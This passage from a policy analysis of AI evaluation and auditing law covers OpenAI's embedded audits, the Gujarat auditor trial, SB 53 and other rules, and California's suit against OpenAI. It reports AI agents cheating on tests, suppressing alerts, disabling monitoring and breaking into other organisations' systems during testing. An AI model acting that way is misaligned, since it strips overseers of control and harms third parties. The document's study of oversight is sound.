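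Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said embedded auditing would work only if auditors really had the same access as employees, "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He is in dispute with the company, but had seen such work in practice during the Hugging Face investigation. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each organisation and kept the final say over much of what each would investigate. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October.

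OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was providing deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz thought Altman had not fulfilled his pledge, but he welcomed credible evaluators doing valuable work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow.

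The rule about employees' remarks could matter more than the missing Slack access. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for two weeks because it was slowing down the work. If the records do not show this and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo cannot report it. The rule protects OpenAI from rumour, since an engineer can be mistaken about another team's decision, but it also gives the company influence over whether Apollo can report the evidence least likely to exist in writing.

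Apollo's main protection is its right to disclose what is missing. Its reports will list the questions it could not assess, and it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and describe how the refusal limits the findings. In the example, readers would not learn about the monitor, but they might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement relevant to whether its monitoring was continuous. This gives the company a reason not to refuse. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer's pilot review, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose the redactions.

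The right to disclose refusals has limits. An evaluator has to decide how prominently to mention a refusal, and wanting to be invited back next year could affect that decision as easily as any other. A long list of exclusions may also become boilerplate that readers skip. Apollo's terms allow it to describe how each gap could change its conclusion, which would make the disclosure more informative.

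### What the trial suggests for AI

AI evaluators work under few of the conditions that made the Gujarat auditors more truthful. METR works without a fee, which achieves part of one of the Gujarat reforms. Developers still choose their evaluators, and no independent body rechecks a random sample of the evaluators' work. Accuracy bonuses would be premature, because nobody can yet measure the accuracy of most judgements about a model's intentions.

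Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms together, so the trial cannot be used to rank them. Their reasoning about how the reforms support one another still suggests priorities. A pooled fund would help mainly where the evaluator is paid a fee, as Accenture is. For METR and Apollo, it would probably matter more to stop the developer from picking the evaluator or quietly dropping it after a bad report. Even with public funding, the UK's AI Security Institute did not get a proper test of GPT-5.5's final safeguards, Transformer reported.

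Independent rechecking looks like the most practical reform to copy. A second organisation could classify a random fifth of the records that the first had examined, without seeing the first's answers. Large disagreements would reveal carelessness or bias, whether towards alarmism or timidity. A recheck would also have helped the Hugging Face investigators, who could not tell how often their AI assistants had missed something important. Rechecking would require a developer to give two organisations the same access, and would not help if both tended to miss the same things.

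Several differences make the comparison with Gujarat uncertain. A return visit there could measure the same chemical at the same pipe, usually within a couple of weeks, whereas two competent evaluators can reasonably disagree about whether a model meant to deceive someone. The trial also had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough to assign at random, but only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and METR has struggled to hire enough researchers. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments in fields where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an embedded evaluator does.

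The small number of evaluators may help keep them accurate. Duflo and colleagues observe that auditors have more reason to be accurate when a few well-known firms dominate a market, because each has a reputation to lose. METR would suffer badly if someone showed that it had hidden a serious fault, whereas an obscure audit firm in Surat could probably survive a scandal. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States did not keep reporting reliable without oversight.

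The other large difference is that AI developers have mostly admitted evaluators by choice, whereas Gujarat's plants risked closure if they submitted no audit. An auditor in Gujarat who lost one client could look for another among hundreds of plants that needed an audit. Each invitation from an AI developer is more valuable, so evaluators have a stronger reason to protect it than the pollution auditors had.

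None of the published cases shows an AI evaluator softening a finding to keep its access. METR reported Sol's cheating, the Hugging Face investigators described a mass attack, and METR told the public that Anthropic's research was accelerating faster than its own staff had expected. But all of these reports were published with the developer's cooperation or after its review, and a softened finding would look much like an ordinary mild one. The developers' influence over scope is easier to see. Evaluators have been limited to six days on site or to samples from a single training run, and the public received one 61-page report as a summary. A company with that much control over what evaluators examine has less need for them to soften their findings.

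Researchers could look for softening more directly by comparing the same evaluator's work under different terms, as the Gujarat study did with auditors. METR has evaluated some models in partnership with developers and others without any company's involvement. Independent readers could score the wording of each report against its results, with the names removed, to see whether METR describes similar results more gently when a partner is involved. METR has published too few reports for a firm answer yet, and the models differ, but each new agreement adds a case.

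## Whether legal duties sharpen testing or turn it into paperwork

Several legislators have begun to turn AI developers' voluntary testing and outside evaluation into legal duties. But companies can respond with new offices, manuals and certificates that do little to make the tests harder to pass.

### How a compliance office becomes proof of compliance

In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) examined how American employers responded to civil rights law. She described a four-step process she called legal endogeneity, in which the organisations a law regulates help to decide what the law means.

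1. Legislators create a vague duty. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not define it or tell employers how to avoid it.
2. Employers build something visible. They wrote equal-opportunity policies, opened offices to run them and set up grievance procedures.
3. Professionals endorse it. Personnel managers and lawyers told other employers that these structures would protect them from lawsuits, and the structures spread. Managers also came to treat many complaints of discrimination as ordinary personality clashes.
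4. Courts accept it. Judges increasingly took the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that an employer had treated people fairly, often without asking whether it worked.

The fourth step goes beyond decoupling, because the structure now helps the employer win in court as well as look respectable. Edelman and four colleagues reported in 2011 that judges increasingly deferred to such structures over time, based on a sample of about 1,000 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Some of those judges may have been right to defer, since a good grievance procedure can prevent discrimination.

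Something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a law requires "adequate adversarial testing". A developer writes a manual for its red team, and consultants recommend it to other developers. Later, a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The judge cannot assess the testing herself, but she rules it adequate because the developer followed the industry's usual manual. A red-teamer who wants a harder test now has to argue against a manual that a court has approved.

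### What a duty gives a tester

Others expect a legal duty to strengthen the red-teamer's position. She may be able to tell a vice-president that a release would be illegal, rather than only unwise, and the company's lawyers would have a reason to support her. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that a careful company would merely fall behind, and a duty that binds every developer weakens that argument.

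Some evidence for this comes from Edelman's own field. In 2006 Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly published a study of 708 American workplaces covering three decades. Diversity training did little to bring more women and black people into management, but making particular people responsible for progress did more. Some programmes also worked better at companies subject to federal affirmative-action rules. The study was not an experiment, but it suggests that a compliance structure can have real effects if someone is answerable for the result.

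SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives testers some protection. California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a "covered employee" as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which seems to include many red-teamers. A developer may not punish such an employee for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, they must update the whistleblower monthly and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A warning can therefore reach the board even if managers would rather drop it.

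The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it remains unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee. The law does not list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report, so it offers little help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI researchers' conversations with METR and Redwood. An employee could take the same concern to the Attorney General, but only with reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law or that the danger was catastrophic. To count as catastrophic, the danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A tester's concern that a chatbot encourages lonely people's delusions would probably not meet that threshold.

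### When companies keep their promises

Environmental law offers better evidence on whether companies do what they promise. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had committed to look for their own violations and disclose them to the federal regulator. These plants were more likely to follow through when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and when they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor compliance records were less likely to do so. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace enforcement that deters violations.

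Inspections helped, while threats did not. One possible explanation is that managers who volunteer feel bound by their promise, while those who sign to escape a penalty have what they wanted once they sign. However, the plants chose whether to volunteer, so those that did may have differed in other ways.

Studies of other industries also suggest that a commitment has little effect without monitoring. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that certified firms in China chose how fully to comply based partly on how closely customers monitored them and what sanctions they expected. In 2016, Short, Toffel and Andrea Hugill reported that audit results also depend on the inspectors. For example, auditors of factories that supplied global brands recorded fewer violations when they had less training.

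AI companies made many of their recent promises under the conditions Short and Toffel found least favourable. In September 2026 the companies were under heavy public pressure, and American regulators did not routinely inspect AI models the way they inspect smokestacks. The companies may still keep their promises, but the earlier evidence gives little reason to rely on them to do so without inspection.

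### New York City's hiring audits

A law can also fail because companies decide it does not apply to them. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool recommends 30% of women and 50% of men for interview, the ratio for women is 0.6 (30 ÷ 50). The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes this figure has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

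For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search for the required documents at 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Employers that published nothing had not necessarily broken the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether they are covered. An outsider could not tell whether such an employer had no covered tool, had decided its tool was exempt, or was ignoring the law. Employers with bad ratios had the most to gain from deciding they were exempt, because publishing the ratios could help somebody sue them.

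Later work found problems with both the audits and their enforcement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed published audits and found problems with the metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups included. They work for a firm that built software for these audits, so they know the problems well but also have a product to promote. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

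The largest AI developers could not avoid attention so easily, because they are few and well known, and journalists read their system cards on the day of release. But AI laws share the problem of having no pass mark, so a company can satisfy a duty to test and publish by accurately reporting an alarming result.

### What the rules require

The table compares the main rules on testing advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill.

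| Rule | Testing duty | Who may test | What the public sees | Who can impose a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Adversarial testing of models with "systemic risk" | The developer; those who sign the Code also commit to outside evaluators, with exceptions | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the European Commission | The Commission |
| California SB 53 | Whatever the developer's own published framework provides | The developer decides | The framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | The state's Attorney General |
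| California SB 813 | None | State-designated verifiers, if a company wants one | The criteria for designation | A state agency can withdraw a verifier's designation |
| California AB 1405 | None | From 2029, only registered auditors for audits under state law | A register of auditors | A state agency can remove an auditor and refer the case for enforcement |
| White House Accord | Internal controls and an outside assessment | An independent evaluator that the company works with | Not stated | Nobody |
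| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Plans for managing severe risks, and independent review | Licensed verifiers | Information about the models | The government could revoke a verifier's licence, among other powers |

The European rules are the most demanding of those in force. The AI Act requires adversarial testing and recommends outside evaluators but does not require them, as NPR reported. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does require them for companies that sign it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

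California relies more on public disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They can include these summaries in an ordinary system card. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public reporting with the European rules, under which companies give comparable information directly to regulators. A violation of the California law carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

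The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* describes amendments to the bill that would have required yearly third-party audits from 2030. The final law only requires a company to describe its approach to using third parties.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, a state agency has until 2028 to set out how it will designate independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to hire one. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029 only registered auditors may carry out certain audits. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier drafts also banned them from taking one within 12 months after the audit, but the final law omits that ban, so an auditor can apply as soon as the audit ends, subject to a general rule against conflicts of interest.

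Illinois has its own law on frontier models, SB 315, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law resembles California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours rather than 15 days to report a serious incident. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed. The Accord creates no legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that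 it names no common auditor or single testing method. It may still have had some effect, since ITPro reported that OpenAI cited it when announcing its four outside assessors in November.

Congress may replace some of the state laws. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July, would require independent audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 17 September and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing. The office of his co-author, Lori Trahan, said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

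### Duties that are easy or hard to satisfy on paper

Legal duties are most open to symbolic compliance when they let the company decide what counts as enough. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, but not to set them at any particular level. The company must then follow its own framework, so a strict and precise one gives the Attorney General more to enforce than a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise replacing "We will test for ten days" with "We will test for an appropriate period".

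The FRONTIER Act's standard is the "adequate mitigation" of catastrophic risk. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, prefers this to fixing one testing method in law, because methods will improve. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide what is adequate. If competing verifiers decide, developers may favour the most lenient. The power to revoke verifiers' licences is meant to prevent this, but because the disasters in question are rare, a lenient verifier could go undiscovered for years.

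SB 813 allows a verifier to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. This prevents a company from openly buying a good report, but the verifier still depends on repeat business, which was part of the problem with Gujarat's pollution auditors.

Edelman's fourth step depends on how courts treat a completed audit. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes an earlier version of the bill that might have protected developers of certified models from liability. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so an injured person can still argue that the audit was poor. Whether this change from the earlier version matters will depend on how closely judges and juries examine the audits.

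Duties tied to a date or an event are harder to satisfy with paperwork alone. Anyone can check whether a developer published its report by the day it released a model. If a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. When it redacts a safety document, it must generally describe what it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A company can still weaken its rules under these duties, but it is harder to do so quietly. The Commission's power to run its own tests is probably the least open to symbolic compliance, because the developer doesn't choose the tester or the questions.

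A reporting rule with a firm deadline can still miss important events if it defines them narrowly. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. The definition covers certain incidents that cause death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in caused no known deaths or injuries and no known damage on the scale of $1 billion. It might count under the deception clause, but a company's lawyers could plausibly argue that it does not.

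### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in on 16 November 2026. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports one claim under the state's unfair competition law and one under public nuisance law. Both laws are much older and broader than SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. No court has ruled on the claims.

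Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in "a flawed and exploitable testing environment", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state treats the adversarial test itself as a source of danger.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

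The state wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two named OpenAI entities, 80 incidents would lead to only $400,000 in penalties, though the court could count differently. A court order could matter much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

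The suit is some evidence against Edelman's prediction. Bonta had signed the 2025 agreement that covered OpenAI's safety committee, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He evidently did not take the committee's existence as proof that OpenAI was testing safely. But he acted after a famous failure, and Edelman mainly describes what courts come to accept over many years of ordinary cases.

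The state's use of OpenAI's own disclosures could also affect future testing. The figure of more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents during testing comes from what the company told Bonta's office. The complaint also cites OpenAI's published finding that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If such disclosures lead to lawsuits, a company's lawyers may advise testers to record less or to stop looking for certain faults. But a company that could not be sued over anything it disclosed could admit a serious failure and carry on.

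Under the self-policing policy that Short and Toffel studied, the US Environmental Protection Agency can reduce or waive part of the penalty for a company that finds a violation itself, reports it promptly and repairs it. The agency can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rules. A similar policy for AI would give testers an argument for telling the authorities about faults early, but a company that reported a fault without fixing it would still be liable.
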